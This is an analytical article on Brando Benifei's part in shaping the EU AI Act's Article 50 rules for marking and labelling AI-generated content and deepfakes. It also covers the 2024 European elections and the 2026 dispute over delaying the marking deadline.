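# Brando Benifei on labelling AI-generated content and deepfakes

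## Benifei's role and how the labelling rules were written, 2021 to 2024

Brando Benifei is an Italian member of the European Parliament who has argued since 2023 that people must be able to tell when AI has made or altered what they see, hear or read. He was one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the Parliament. The Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 50 requires companies that build generative systems to attach a machine-readable signal to the systems' output (marking), and organisations that publish deepfakes to add a notice that people can see or hear (labelling). The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content that an AI system has generated or manipulated, that resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events, and that would falsely appear authentic or truthful.

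Benifei has sat in the European Parliament since 2014 with the Socialists and Democrats, its main centre-left group, and is in his third term. He and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal Renew group, were co-rapporteurs for the AI Act, responsible for drafting the Parliament's changes to the bill and negotiating its final wording. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in the Parliament's legislative record, credits both with the joint report on the Act that two committees adopted in May 2023. The Parliament Magazine named Benifei best member of the 2019–2024 term for this work, according to a conference biography, *Brando Benifei*. He has since become his group's coordinator on the trade committee and chair of the Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States.

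An EU law begins with a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. The Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council of the European Union, where national ministers sit, each decide what to change, and the law passes only when both adopt the same text. Most of the bargaining takes place in trilogues, closed meetings between negotiators from the three institutions. The rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's changes, has real influence over this process. But committees and the full chamber vote on the draft, and the Council has to agree to it, so a sentence of the finished law can seldom be attributed to one person.

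The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, a note of 24 November 2023, the Council settled its position on 6 December 2022 and the Parliament on 14 June 2023, the day the first trilogue opened. Three more followed in July and October, and negotiators left the hardest subjects for a fifth on 6 December. European Sources Online dates the informal agreement to 9 December 2023, the Parliament's final vote to 13 March 2024 and publication to 12 July 2024.

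### The deepfake clause up to June 2023

Article 52 of the Commission's proposal contained a short set of transparency rules. Providers had to design systems so that people knew they were interacting with AI. Users, meaning the organisations operating the systems (called "deployers" in the final law), had to inform people exposed to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems. Users who made deepfakes with AI had to disclose that the content was artificial. The Commission did not prescribe the form of this disclosure. It also exempted uses that the law authorised for fighting crime, and any use necessary for freedom of expression or the freedom of the arts and sciences, with safeguards for other people's rights.

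The two rapporteurs first wanted much stricter rules. Benifei and Tudorache (2022) proposed changes to the committees in their *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation*, dated 20 April. In the accompanying explanation, which the European Parliament (2022) published, they argued that deepfakes impersonating real persons and editorial content written by AI were deceptive enough to fall under both the transparency rules and the requirements for high-risk systems, the Act's most demanding category short of a ban. Of the drafting steps on deepfakes, this is the one most clearly attributed to Benifei, jointly with Tudorache.

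The idea was not adopted. The European Parliament approved its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to its summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. *Regulating Deep Fakes in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (Łabuz, 2023) compared that position with the Commission's proposal and found that deepfakes were still in the "limited risk" group, where disclosure is the main obligation.

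The European Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023 made the disclosure requirement stricter. The notice had to be "appropriate, timely, clear and visible" and, whenever possible, name whoever generated or manipulated the content. The amendments defined disclosure as labelling that the recipient could clearly see. Information also had to be accessible to children and people with disabilities. Evidently creative, satirical or fictional works needed only a lighter notice that did not hamper the display of the work. The Council's position would have exempted such works altogether.

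Unlike the Commission's clause, the Parliament's covered only depictions of people appearing to say or do things they had not said or done, without their consent. Łabuz thought this a mistake. He cited a fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon that spread on social media in May 2023 and briefly pushed down share prices in New York. The image did not need to show a recognisable person to have this effect. He also noticed that the amended Article 52 mentioned text while the Parliament's new definition of a deepfake did not, and suggested a separate provision for AI-written text as one solution.

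The Parliament also added a new Article 28b on foundation models, the large general models on which chatbots and image generators run. Companies providing such models for generative AI would have to build in safeguards against illegal content and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. They would also have to comply with the first paragraph of Article 52, which required people to be told that they were interacting with an AI system. When Benifei publicly argued for labels that June, the articles the Parliament had just adopted required deepfakes to be labelled, but they did not require companies to put a machine-readable signal into the pictures or text their models generated.

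### Where machine-readable marking came in

The requirement to mark AI-generated content was added to the draft law during the trilogues. In a Council of the European Union note of 17 October 2023, Spain, which then chaired the Council as its Presidency, told member states that it had only "potential landing zones" on foundation models, without concrete drafting. Another Council note, of 28 November, contains a proposed list of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. The last duty was to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text were "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The law now uses almost the same wording.

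The wording therefore seems to date from between those two notes, though somebody may have raised the idea earlier. Its author is unknown. The Presidency described the whole package on general-purpose models as a compromise prepared at technical level that merged elements of both institutions' positions, and it credited no individual. Benifei led the Parliament's side with Tudorache and can fairly share the credit for a deal that includes marking, but there is no good basis for saying he wrote the wording.

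In November the duty fell on providers of models, but the final text places it on providers of AI systems, the finished products that people use. A company that builds an image application on somebody else's model and sells it under its own name therefore has to make sure the application's output carries a mark. The negotiators also added the cost of implementation to the factors for judging a technical solution, and wrote in an exception for ordinary editing tools.

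Article 52 changed in the same weeks. A Council of the European Union table of 1 December sets the three institutions' versions beside a draft agreement. The negotiators had dropped the Parliament's requirement to name the maker of a deepfake. They had also taken text out of the deepfake clause and created a separate duty for it, much as Łabuz had recommended in October. The duty covered only text that informs the public on matters of public interest, with an exception for text that a human had reviewed. The table corrects an earlier version, which opened the exception to a publisher who "is liable or holds editorial responsibility". The corrected wording kept only editorial responsibility. The correction also added voluntary codes of practice on detection and labelling. Article 52 became Article 50 when the lawyers renumbered the Act in 2024.

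### What Article 50 requires

The duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional activity. Someone who makes a deepfake of a neighbour for private amusement is therefore not a deployer and has no labelling duty under the Act, although other laws may well apply.

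Under the final text, which the Council of the European Union issued in 2024, providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them as artificial.

The marking duty does not apply where a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the deployer's input. A tool that corrects spelling or brightens a photograph would presumably be exempt. Article 50 sets no threshold for when an alteration becomes substantial.

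Providers must also make their technical solutions "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible". The feasibility condition limits how good the mark has to be, but it does not obviously excuse a provider from marking at all. Authorities have to take into account the type of content, the cost and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a method that is good enough one year may fall short a few years later. For the same reason, a provider is not automatically in breach because somebody removed its mark.

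Deployers must tell people when they are exposed to an emotion recognition system or a biometric categorisation system, which sorts people by bodily characteristics. They must also disclose that a deepfake is artificial. If the deepfake is part of an evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, they need only disclose that such content exists, in a way that does not spoil the work. A line in a film's credits might be enough. The Council's earlier position would have removed the duty for such works.

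Deployers must also disclose when text they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest has been generated or manipulated by AI. This rule has a wide exception. Text needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper whose editors check an article drafted by AI can print it without a notice. The exception covers only text, so the newspaper would still have to label a deepfake photograph beside the article.

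This information must reach people clearly, and no later than when they first encounter the system or the content. Each duty has some exception for law enforcement. Under Article 99 of the Act, breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The top tier of fines, up to €35 million or 7%, is for banned practices. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) confirm that Article 50 applies from 2 August 2026, although an amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), changed some of the Act's dates. The last paragraph of Article 50 led to the voluntary Code of Practice on marking and labelling.

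### How marks work and how they get lost

Marking applies to more material than labelling. An AI-generated cartoon dragon needs a mark because it is synthetic, but no label because nobody would take it for a real creature. A realistic AI video of a living footballer endorsing a drink needs both. The company behind the video generator marks the file, and the advertiser that publishes it adds the label. Viewers learn nothing from a mark unless software detects it and displays the result, and Article 50 does not require social networks, as such, to do this.

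*Recital 133*, part of the Act's explanatory text copied on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says lawmakers wanted marking because people find it increasingly hard to tell synthetic content from authentic content. Machines are supposed to help when people can't tell the difference. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study for the Commission, reviewed the available methods for images and video and found that none was complete in every context. Two of these methods matter most here.

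Signed metadata is a note attached to a file. When a system generates an image, it records in the file that the image is AI-made and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the image. The provider then digitally signs the note and hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the note came from that provider and that nobody has changed the image since. The best-known standard is C2PA, from a coalition whose members include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC.

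The note is easy to remove because it is stored beside the picture in the same file. Many platforms strip metadata from uploaded images to save space or protect privacy; Fritz reports that a C2PA block often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than the media itself. Cropping an image and saving it in a program that ignores the standard also removes the note, and a screenshot creates a new file without it. A valid signature can also protect a false statement, because C2PA does not require anyone to verify the information before signing it.

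A watermark is a signal inside the content. The generator shifts the values of many pixels by amounts too small to notice, following a hidden pattern that a detector can look for across the whole image. Copying the picture also copies the pattern, so a watermark can survive a screenshot that wipes out the metadata. Heavy compression, cropping, added noise or redrawing the image with a second AI model can weaken the watermark until the detector misses it. Text has less room for a hidden signal. A generator can favour certain words according to a secret rule, which leaves a statistical trace in a long passage, but a thorough paraphrase removes it. When a model is free to download, users who run it themselves can often delete the watermarking step.

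## His case for labels before the 2024 European elections

On 17 June 2023, three days after the Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act, Benifei made his most direct public argument for labels as a way to protect elections. Europeans were due to elect a new Parliament the following June. Romain L'Hostis, who interviewed him for the French station euradio, said many citizens feared that AI might become a source of manipulation in those elections, and asked for his opinion. The transcript appears in euradio's *Plénière au Parlement* (2023).

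Benifei agreed that the risk existed, but he did not describe a particular kind of attack or estimate how likely one was. He spent most of his answer on trust. He wanted people to feel confident that public institutions could govern AI, rather than scared of the technology, and he offered the transparency rules in the Parliament's text as a reason for that confidence. He wanted fake images and audio that show people saying or doing things they have not done to be recognisable as fake. Without control and rules, he said, "truth and false will be impossible to distinguish". The transcript is garbled where he describes the rule for AI-generated content in general, so his position is clear only on deepfakes.

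His warning is broader than the common fear that one convincing video will swing a close vote. Voters who know that fakes are circulating but cannot identify them also have a reason to doubt genuine recordings. In *Artificial intelligence, democracy and elections*, a briefing for members of the Parliament, Adam and Hocquard (2023) pointed out that a politician caught on a real recording can escape responsibility by calling it AI-generated, a consequence Benifei did not mention.

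According to the same briefing, OpenAI's own detection tool correctly identified only 26% of AI-written texts in the company's evaluation, which is a reason to doubt that software could reliably detect AI content. Labels have a more obvious problem, because people who make fakes to deceive voters are the least likely to label them. Benifei did not address this problem in the interview, which was short and covered the whole Act.

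A few days earlier, in the chamber debate of 13 June, he had asked for particular attention to the provisions on flagging AI-generated content online, so that users could identify it easily, according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying*. He told euradio that he expected many governments to be supportive. They had settled their position before generative AI became so prominent, and had not really dealt with the question. But he could not rule out that lobbying would change their attitude.

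### How he proposed to get round the calendar

L'Hostis then pointed out that the rules would not be in operation before the elections. Benifei answered that it would be "crucial" to use the AI Pact, the Commission's plan for companies to apply parts of the Act voluntarily before they had to. He said the EU could use the Pact to push developers to adopt some measures early, reducing the risk of disinformation. Companies could be persuaded more easily because these measures would become mandatory anyway.

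This argument is reasonable, because a company that must build a labelling system by a certain date loses fairly little by building it a year sooner. It is weaker when nobody yet knows what the law will require, and in June 2023 the draft still lacked the marking duty that would later matter most to developers.

Benifei also had a legal route in mind. On 14 June he told reporters that, in his personal opinion, "we should discuss early implementation for foundation models and generative AI". Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* adds that he pointed to the importance of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. Mangin's *‘AI Act’, Brando Benifei plans to raise issue* reports that, at a conference in Brussels a week later, he said he planned to raise early or partial application at the next round of talks with the Council, though "it could be a bit tricky".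 He also wanted the Pact to start as soon as possible, but warned that it must not disturb the work on the law itself.

Under the timetable the institutions finally agreed, the law could not have required labels in time for the election. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than seven weeks after voting ended on 9 June, so even a labelling duty that applied immediately would have come too late. Negotiators kept the ordinary two-year period for the labelling duties in Article 50, while setting shorter periods of six months for the bans and twelve months for the rules on general-purpose models.

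Elections are much less prominent in Benifei's later statements from this period. In June 2023 he promised to "counter dangers to our democracies and freedoms" in the talks with the Council, according to the Parliament's press release, reprinted in the Bulgarian Industrial Association's *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*. In his short speech before the vote, in the European Parliament's *Forordningen om kunstig intelligens* (2023), he spoke in equally general terms of preserving democracies while supporting innovation. Neither statement mentions deepfakes.

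When the negotiators reached their deal in December 2023, the European Parliament quoted Benifei on rights, business and correct implementation. In ANSA's *EU reaches historic agreement for world's first AI rules* (2023), he attacked governments, including Italy's, that wanted more freedom to monitor and profile citizens. After the final vote in March 2024, he said that companies and institutions would need support because the regulation "will not be mandatory right away". Baccini (2024), who reports this remark in *Innovation, transparency, and risk*, goes on to link the AI Pact to the June elections, but that link is Baccini's own. The evidence that Benifei explicitly argued for the Pact as an election measure therefore comes mainly from the euradio interview.

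### The Pact and its substitutes

The Commission had the elections in mind when it launched the Pact. According to Baccini (2023), in *The world’s first legislation on artificial intelligence developments and uses*, it opened a call for interest on 16 November 2023 to get companies to act early, particularly on generative AI. About 100 companies had expressed interest by December, according to a Commission statement reprinted on IEU Monitoring, but this did not commit them to anything. The Commission planned discussions for the first half of 2024 and would invite companies to publish their commitments only after the Act's formal adoption, which left very little time before the June elections.

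The first companies signed AI Pact pledges on 25 September 2024, 108 days after voting ended. The European Commission's *Over a hundred companies sign EU AI Pact pledges* (2024) lists three core commitments for every signatory: a strategy for governing AI, an inventory of systems likely to count as high-risk, and training for staff. Labelling deepfakes was optional. More than half of the signatories made additional pledges, but these also included human oversight and risk mitigation, so the figure does not show how many promised labelling.

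Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI were among the first 115 signatories of the EU AI Pact, while Meta and the French developer Mistral were absent, according to Agence Europe's *Meta notably absent among EU AI Pact signatories*. The European Commission has since counted more than 230 companies, but its published list still does not include Meta, Mistral, TikTok or X. The pledges are not legally binding. Benifei had presented the Pact as a bridge to the 2024 elections, but it failed as one because it was not yet in operation when people voted.

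Other voluntary arrangements partly took its place. On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, technology companies including Meta, OpenAI, Microsoft and X signed an accord against the deceptive use of AI in that year's elections. According to Helberger and de Vreese (2024), in *Caught between grand ambitions and small print*, the companies promised to limit the creation of deceptive election content, attach signals showing where content came from, try to detect AI material, respond to it quickly and proportionately, and raise public awareness. The two Amsterdam researchers, writing on 7 June, during the voting, thought it was too early to say how well the companies were doing.

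They expected the AI Act to turn most of these promises into legal duties, which was close to Benifei's reasoning about the Pact. They also found a weakness in the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover AI intended to influence how people vote. If a developer's terms of use prohibit campaigning, a party that campaigns with the system anyway would carry most of the legal burden, including duties about training data that it cannot check.

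On 26 March 2024, the Commission issued guidelines for platforms under the DSA. It asked the largest social networks to label AI-generated content such as deepfakes clearly, and announced stress tests for late April, according to DW's *EU asks Facebook, TikTok to identify and label AI deepfakes* (2024). *The Generative AI Factor at the Ballot Box* (Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón, 2024), a study for the Kofi Annan Foundation and Democracy Reporting International, describes the guidelines in more detail. Under the guidelines, platforms that let users create AI content should make it detectable, for instance with watermarks or metadata. Platforms that spread such content should label deepfakes in a way that survives resharing, let advertisers declare AI material, and adapt their moderation systems to look for AI content.

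These guidelines were not binding, but they had some legal weight because they helped the Commission assess whether a platform was complying with the DSA. They also did not cover every relevant service. Telegram was too small to count as a very large platform and could at most take them as inspiration. Image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion fell outside the DSA because they do not transmit or host other people's content in the way the law requires. The Commission had asked eight large platforms and search engines for information about their policies on generative AI, but by October 2024 it had taken no further action on those requests.

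In April 2024, all ten European political parties endorsed a code of conduct drafted by the Commission and International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that works on democracy, according to Brussels Signal's *Left and right agree as EP election guidelines receive rare cross-party support* (2024). The code required clear labels on AI-generated campaign material and strongly encouraged watermarks. It went further than the AI Act by covering every AI-made picture, not only deepfakes. Most of the EU's new binding rules on political advertising would only apply from October 2025, after the elections, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strengthens rules on campaigning ahead of 2024 elections*.

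### What researchers found in the campaign

Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón asked researchers in France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden how common generative AI had been in the campaign, who had used it and for what purpose. They checked the answers against other studies and interviews with experts. Their main finding was that there had been no significant and widespread use. Most of the AI content they found was still images, and the most consistent users were far-right parties in France, Germany and Italy. Because the study collected cases and expert judgements rather than a random sample of posts, it cannot be used to estimate how much of the campaign material was AI-generated.

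France had the most easily identifiable cases. AI Forensics, a non-profit group, found 51 instances of AI-generated imagery on large platforms there in May and June, mostly linked to two far-right parties, the National Rally and Reconquest. Some of the 51 may belong to the national election that followed the European vote, since the period covers both. Three people reviewed the images using reverse image searches and detection software. The National Rally's campaign "L'Europe Sans Eux" ("Europe without them") used AI images on all the major networks and labelled none of them.

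In Italy, the research group Alliance4Europe identified 19 posts by Matteo Salvini and his party, Lega, that contained AI-generated images. The first, on 22 May, showed Europe as a pregnant Jesus Christ and Italy as a traditional happy family. Others played on fear of Muslims. Neither the party nor the platforms added labels. In Germany, regional branches of the Alternative für Deutschland posted portraits of young people who did not exist, with captions explaining why they supported the party.

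The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) investigated Identity and Democracy, the far-right group to which the National Rally and Lega belonged. The group had been using AI images since at least autumn 2023. DFRLab's *Far-right parties employed generative AI ahead of European Parliament elections* (2024) reports dozens of instances, only one of them labelled, and concludes that nearly all violated the April code. That is slightly unfair to posts from before April, when the code was not yet in place, but compliance among the later posts was very poor.

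There were also fakes closer to the kind Benifei had described:

- TikTok accounts showed three invented young relatives of Marine Le Pen and Marion Maréchal, made with face-swapping software, who endorsed the two politicians' parties. Some videos had more than 600,000 views before they were deleted. The anonymous creator called the project a social experiment about the dangers of deepfakes.
- In February 2024 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, shared a video in which a France 24 presenter seemed to report that Emmanuel Macron had cancelled a trip to Kyiv because of a Ukrainian assassination plot. AI had imitated the presenter's voice. The clip had already passed through pro-Russian Telegram groups and news sites.
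- A fake image of a farmers' roadblock in Poland reached a large audience in March after a conservative journalist and a member of the national parliament shared it. It contained distorted people and vehicles, and flags that were far too large.

A study at the University of Texas at Austin, which also covered the French and British national elections, reached a similar overall conclusion. According to ANSA's *EP poll not deepfake Armageddon some media predicted* (2024), the European vote had not been the "deepfake Armageddon" that some media had predicted, but deepfakes of politicians had become part of public debate in several countries. The Texas researchers concluded that voluntary agreements had not stopped people from sharing them. They also cited a report by the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch that OpenAI and other companies had not followed rules against producing realistic images of candidates.

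The far-right images and the deepfakes raise different legal questions. Nobody would mistake a picture of a pregnant Jesus for a real photograph, so even under today's Article 50 Lega would probably not have to label it. The images of invented party supporters are harder to classify because they look real but show people who don't exist. The false France 24 report is a clear deepfake, but its makers would have been unlikely to obey a labelling rule. It circulated as a recording of a television screen, which would have removed any signed metadata.

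Platform rules also left gaps. Meta required users to label realistic AI video and audio but not AI images, which were the most common form in this campaign. It relied on its own systems to find those images, although its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, had said in February 2024 that it was "not yet possible to identify all AI-generated content". X gave users no labelling tool. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón accepted that detection was hard, but argued that platforms could at least have checked the accounts of parties and politicians by hand, as small civil society groups had done.

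### Why a quiet election settles little

These findings are too thin to show that Benifei's worry was unfounded. Researchers could count only what they recognised, and much of that was crude or openly artificial. Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón say that nobody can give the exact level of use when even the platforms struggle to identify AI content. A cloned voice in a private message group, or a few thousand AI-written comments, would probably not have appeared in these counts.

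Access to data was a further problem. Meta had decided to retire CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and researchers used to follow public posts in real time. Borsari (2024) reports in *AI and disinformation* that the Commission opened proceedings against the company at the end of April, partly because it suspected that the decision left no effective outside tool for monitoring the elections. A low count of deepfakes is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been with good access, although this does not mean that many went undetected.

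The studies also counted content without measuring its effect on anyone's beliefs or vote. Benifei warned that people would lose the ability to tell true from false. That harm would show up as distrust of real material, which a count of fakes cannot capture. The Texas researchers thought this was already a danger, because voters who are unsure about particular deepfakes start to question campaign communication in general. As far as ANSA's account shows, they did not measure how many voters had reached that point.

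Some headlines claimed that generative AI was about to overwhelm the 2024 vote, and the quiet election counts against that claim. Benifei said only that the risk was real and that rules were needed to control it, and he gave no date. This makes his warning hard to refute, which is also a weakness.

Voluntary labels also cannot explain the lack of visible damage, because nearly all the documented party images lacked them. There are other explanations. Thorsten Quandt, a communication researcher at the University of Münster, argued in an interview with Denkovski and Alvarado Rincón that a society's vulnerability to any kind of disinformation depends largely on its trust in journalism and in its political system. The fakes of early 2024 were also often of poor quality, and some parties may have had little use for them. The studies included no comparison that could separate these causes.

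The evidence bears more on Benifei's plan than on his warning. He had hoped that the prospect of a binding law would persuade companies to act early. The companies' pledges came after the vote, and the parties that used AI images most broke a written promise to label them, with no apparent consequences. The Texas researchers concluded that governments' ability to enforce such commitments mattered more than the commitments themselves. Their conclusion supports the early legal duty Benifei had suggested on 14 June 2023 and weakens the case for relying on the Pact he recommended to euradio's listeners three days later.

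## His defence of the rules and the dispute over delay, 2024 to mid-2026

Once the Parliament had passed the AI Act, Benifei talked mostly about putting it into practice. Before the June 2024 elections, the consultancy Publyon asked him whether to expect more AI legislation in the next term, for example on copyright, deepfakes or skills. He wanted a new directive on AI at the workplace, which a special committee of the Parliament had recommended in 2022 and which, he said, the AI Act could not cover for reasons of legal competence. He saw no need for new copyright rules until the existing ones had been tried. He did not address deepfakes, though he may have taken the same view of them, since the Act had just settled the labelling duty.

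The interviewer also mentioned a voluntary G7 code that included pledges to watermark AI-generated media. Benifei hoped that the G7's work would be meaningful and "not just a space for empty promises". He still advised companies to join the AI Pact as soon as possible. He now defended the Act as a whole largely on economic grounds, arguing that rules would build trust and that people who trusted AI would use it more.

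At a media conference in New Delhi on 27 February 2025, Benifei gave a different reason for transparency. He said that rules on AI-generated content were essential to protect the creativity of writers, designers and musicians (Bose, 2025, *Member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei*). He also wanted the rules to prevent the spread of fake news and of deceptive material that people could use for disinformation or crime. He thought other countries did not need to copy the AI Act but should share some principles, including transparency about AI-generated content and protection for creative workers.

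Article 50 helps creative workers only indirectly. A notice may help an audience choose human work over synthetic work, but it gives an illustrator no payment and no say over whether a company trains a model on her drawings. The Act also does not require a visible label on an AI-generated cartoon that competes with her work.

That September, he told the Parliament that the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum had to address AI, disinformation and the responsibilities of large platforms, but he did not mention labels.

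Benifei (2025) mentioned disinformation only briefly in *La costruzione dell'AI Act*, his essay on the law for the Italian *BioLaw Journal*. He named GPT-4, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion as tools that people were using in many settings, often without knowing how companies had trained them. Such models, he wrote, can generate misleading content, reproduce discriminatory bias or feed disinformation campaigns. He then listed the duties that the Parliament had introduced for them, such as technical documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk monitoring and incident reporting. The essay does not mention deepfakes, watermarks or Article 50.

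He gave much more space to biometric surveillance. He wrote that the Parliament had opposed facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing and the sorting of people by sensitive characteristics, and called this a political line it could not cross. The essay does not mention labels, which suggests that he did not regard them as the hardest or most distinctive part of his work on the Act. This does not show that he thought them unimportant, because the essay is short and covers the whole negotiation.

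### Free speech and the duty to disclose

His most direct defence of the transparency rules after 2023 came on 8 October 2025, in a debate on EU digital law that covered much more than AI labels. The US administration was alleging that Europe unfairly targeted American technology companies, according to the European Parliament's *Promoting and protecting digital sovereignty in the EU* (2025). A month earlier, Benifei had told the chamber that Donald Trump was threatening sanctions because he disliked European laws. Agence Europe's *Between accusations of censorship and strategic autonomy* reports that groups on the left and right clashed over freedom of expression and foreign interference. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner present, was promoting enforcement of the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition rules for the largest platforms.

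In his prepared speech Benifei rejected "blackmail and pressure" from large technology companies and foreign governments, and asked for a European digital authority to enforce the rules centrally. A colleague then raised an example involving AI and disinformation. Benifei answered in English that free speech had often come up on his visits to the United States, and that people had sometimes used it "to cover economic interests". He said the EU should fully implement its rules against disinformation and the lack of transparency. "We have them in the AI Act", he said, and Europe should not give them up for an "absurd idea of unregulated free speech". The German party Partei des Fortschritts has published his answer in a collection of plenary speeches.

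His remark about the economic motives of some critics may be true of some companies, but he gave no example, and an objection can be sound even if the person making it stands to gain.

The objection is that a labelling duty forces speakers to say something they would rather leave out. They must also judge whether a clip "would falsely appear authentic" or is "evidently" satirical, and an authority that disagrees can impose a large fine. A cautious publisher might drop a parody, or add a notice so prominent that the joke fails. Labels can also mislead. If a campaign uses AI to translate a politician's real speech and match her lips to the new language, it would probably have to disclose the manipulation, and some viewers might conclude that she never gave the speech. A critic could add that governments that start by requiring notices may later want to decide which statements are true.

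Article 50 partly addresses this. It does not prohibit deepfakes or require anyone to remove them, and its disclosure duty applies whether or not their message is true. A party may publish an AI video of an opponent, however unfair, as long as it discloses that the video is artificial, although defamation law or a platform's rules may still apply. The exceptions for private use and satire reduce the burden further. The negotiators also dropped a requirement to name a deepfake's maker, which would have been a more serious threat to anonymous speech.

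Some of the burden remains, especially in borderline cases, and whether it is proportionate depends on how authorities use their power to fine. But a duty to disclose how a recording was made restricts speech far less than a power to take it down. Benifei could have made this argument, which is stronger than the one about motives. His reply also blurred the distinction by describing the rules as a way "to prevent disinformation". Article 50 requires disclosure of where some content comes from. It does not require labels on false stories written by humans, and a labelled video can still contain a false story.

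Two weeks later, in a debate about the Commission's fine on Google, he argued that advertising monopolies drain money from the press and that the EU had to apply its rules to defend citizens' right to free and plural news. As the transatlantic dispute continued, the United States imposed travel bans on civil society leaders and on Thierry Breton, a former Commissioner who had helped establish the EU's digital rules. The Parliament condemned the bans, according to its *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*.

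### How the marking deadline moved

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI omnibus, a set of amendments to the AI Act that it presented as simplification. Most of the argument concerned high-risk systems, whose rules the Commission wanted to postpone by up to sixteen months. It proposed a shorter delay for the marking of AI-generated content. Providers whose generative systems were already on the market by the original deadline of 2 August 2026 would get six more months, until 2 February 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the Parliament (Niestadt, 2026).

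Benifei criticised the Commission's package in the chamber six days later. He supported simpler procedures for start-ups and smaller companies, as he had in October, and wanted more staff and expertise for the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises the most powerful models. But he said it was unacceptable to deregulate, remove transparency, delay expected measures or weaken data protection, and that the proposal did some of this. He said Europe should instead invest more and complete its capital markets to compete with the United States and China.

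The speech is clear on the principle of delay but does not mention marking. The debate covered a broad digital package, and its longest delay was for high-risk systems. "Transparency" could also have referred to another part of the proposal, in which the Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to enter a system in a public database when they had decided for themselves that it was not high-risk.

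The European Parliament adopted its position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. It wanted existing systems to comply by 2 November 2026, which halved the Commission's grace period to three months. In the early hours of 7 May, negotiators for the Parliament and the Council settled on a deadline of 2 December, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. They also agreed to ban "nudifier" systems. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, and the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026) records that the governments adopted the law on 29 June.

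The final delay was four months and applied only to systems placed on the market before 2 August 2026. A company that launched a new image generator in September had to mark the generator's output from the first day. The European Parliament's *AI Act* calls the postponed rules "watermarking obligations", but they cover any machine-readable mark, including signed metadata. Deployers still had to label deepfakes from August 2026.

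This left a gap in the autumn of 2026. A business that made a deepfake with an older generator had to label it, but the company behind the generator did not yet have to mark the file. Private users had no labelling duty, so the Act did not require any label or mark on deepfakes they made with the same generator during those months.

### The arguments over more time

Industry mainly argued that companies would receive their instructions too late. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a position paper from a trade association for digital businesses, pointed out in February that nobody planned to write harmonised standards for Article 50. Companies can follow these technical standards to show that they comply with a law. Without them, companies would have to rely on the Commission's guidelines and a voluntary code of practice, neither of which the association expected before June 2026. It asked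 for a grace period of twelve months instead of six, covering all the main duties in Article 50, including those of deployers. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, another technology association, also wanted to double the grace period for marking.

This is a fair point for providers. A marking system must be robust and work with other companies' tools, and building one in spring is wasteful if a code published in June recommends another design. But providers had known the wording of the duty since July 2024, and the code is voluntary, so they could have started with the methods they already had.

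The case for delaying deployers' duties is weaker. DIGITALEUROPE argued that these duties depend on the availability of marking tools. But a deployer knows without a hidden signal that the content is artificial, because it used the AI system itself. It may need guidance on which images count as deepfakes or where to put the notice, but that guidance hardly takes a year to apply. The final law gave deployers no extra time for labelling.

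BEUC, which represents more than 40 national consumer organisations, put the opposite case in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It argued that people cannot judge whether information is reliable unless they are told that AI generated or manipulated it, and it was particularly concerned about advertising, influencer marketing and disinformation. It wanted the transparency duties to apply from the original date. If lawmakers insisted on an extension, BEUC said, it should at least be unconditional, strictly limited in time and non-renewable.

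BEUC described the proposal as a suspension of labelling for generative AI, which makes it sound broader than it was. The delay applied to machine-readable marks, which consumers do not see, and not to the visible notices on deepfakes. BEUC's objection still has some merit, because platforms and fact-checkers can use the marks to find synthetic material that nobody has labelled. The delay also covered the systems people were already using, so it affected most of the synthetic content in circulation.

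The consumer group also complained that the companies asking for a pause were mainly responsible for the slow work on standards. That may be true for high-risk systems, but it does not apply to marking, where there were no standards to wait for and the late documents were the Commission's guidelines and the code.

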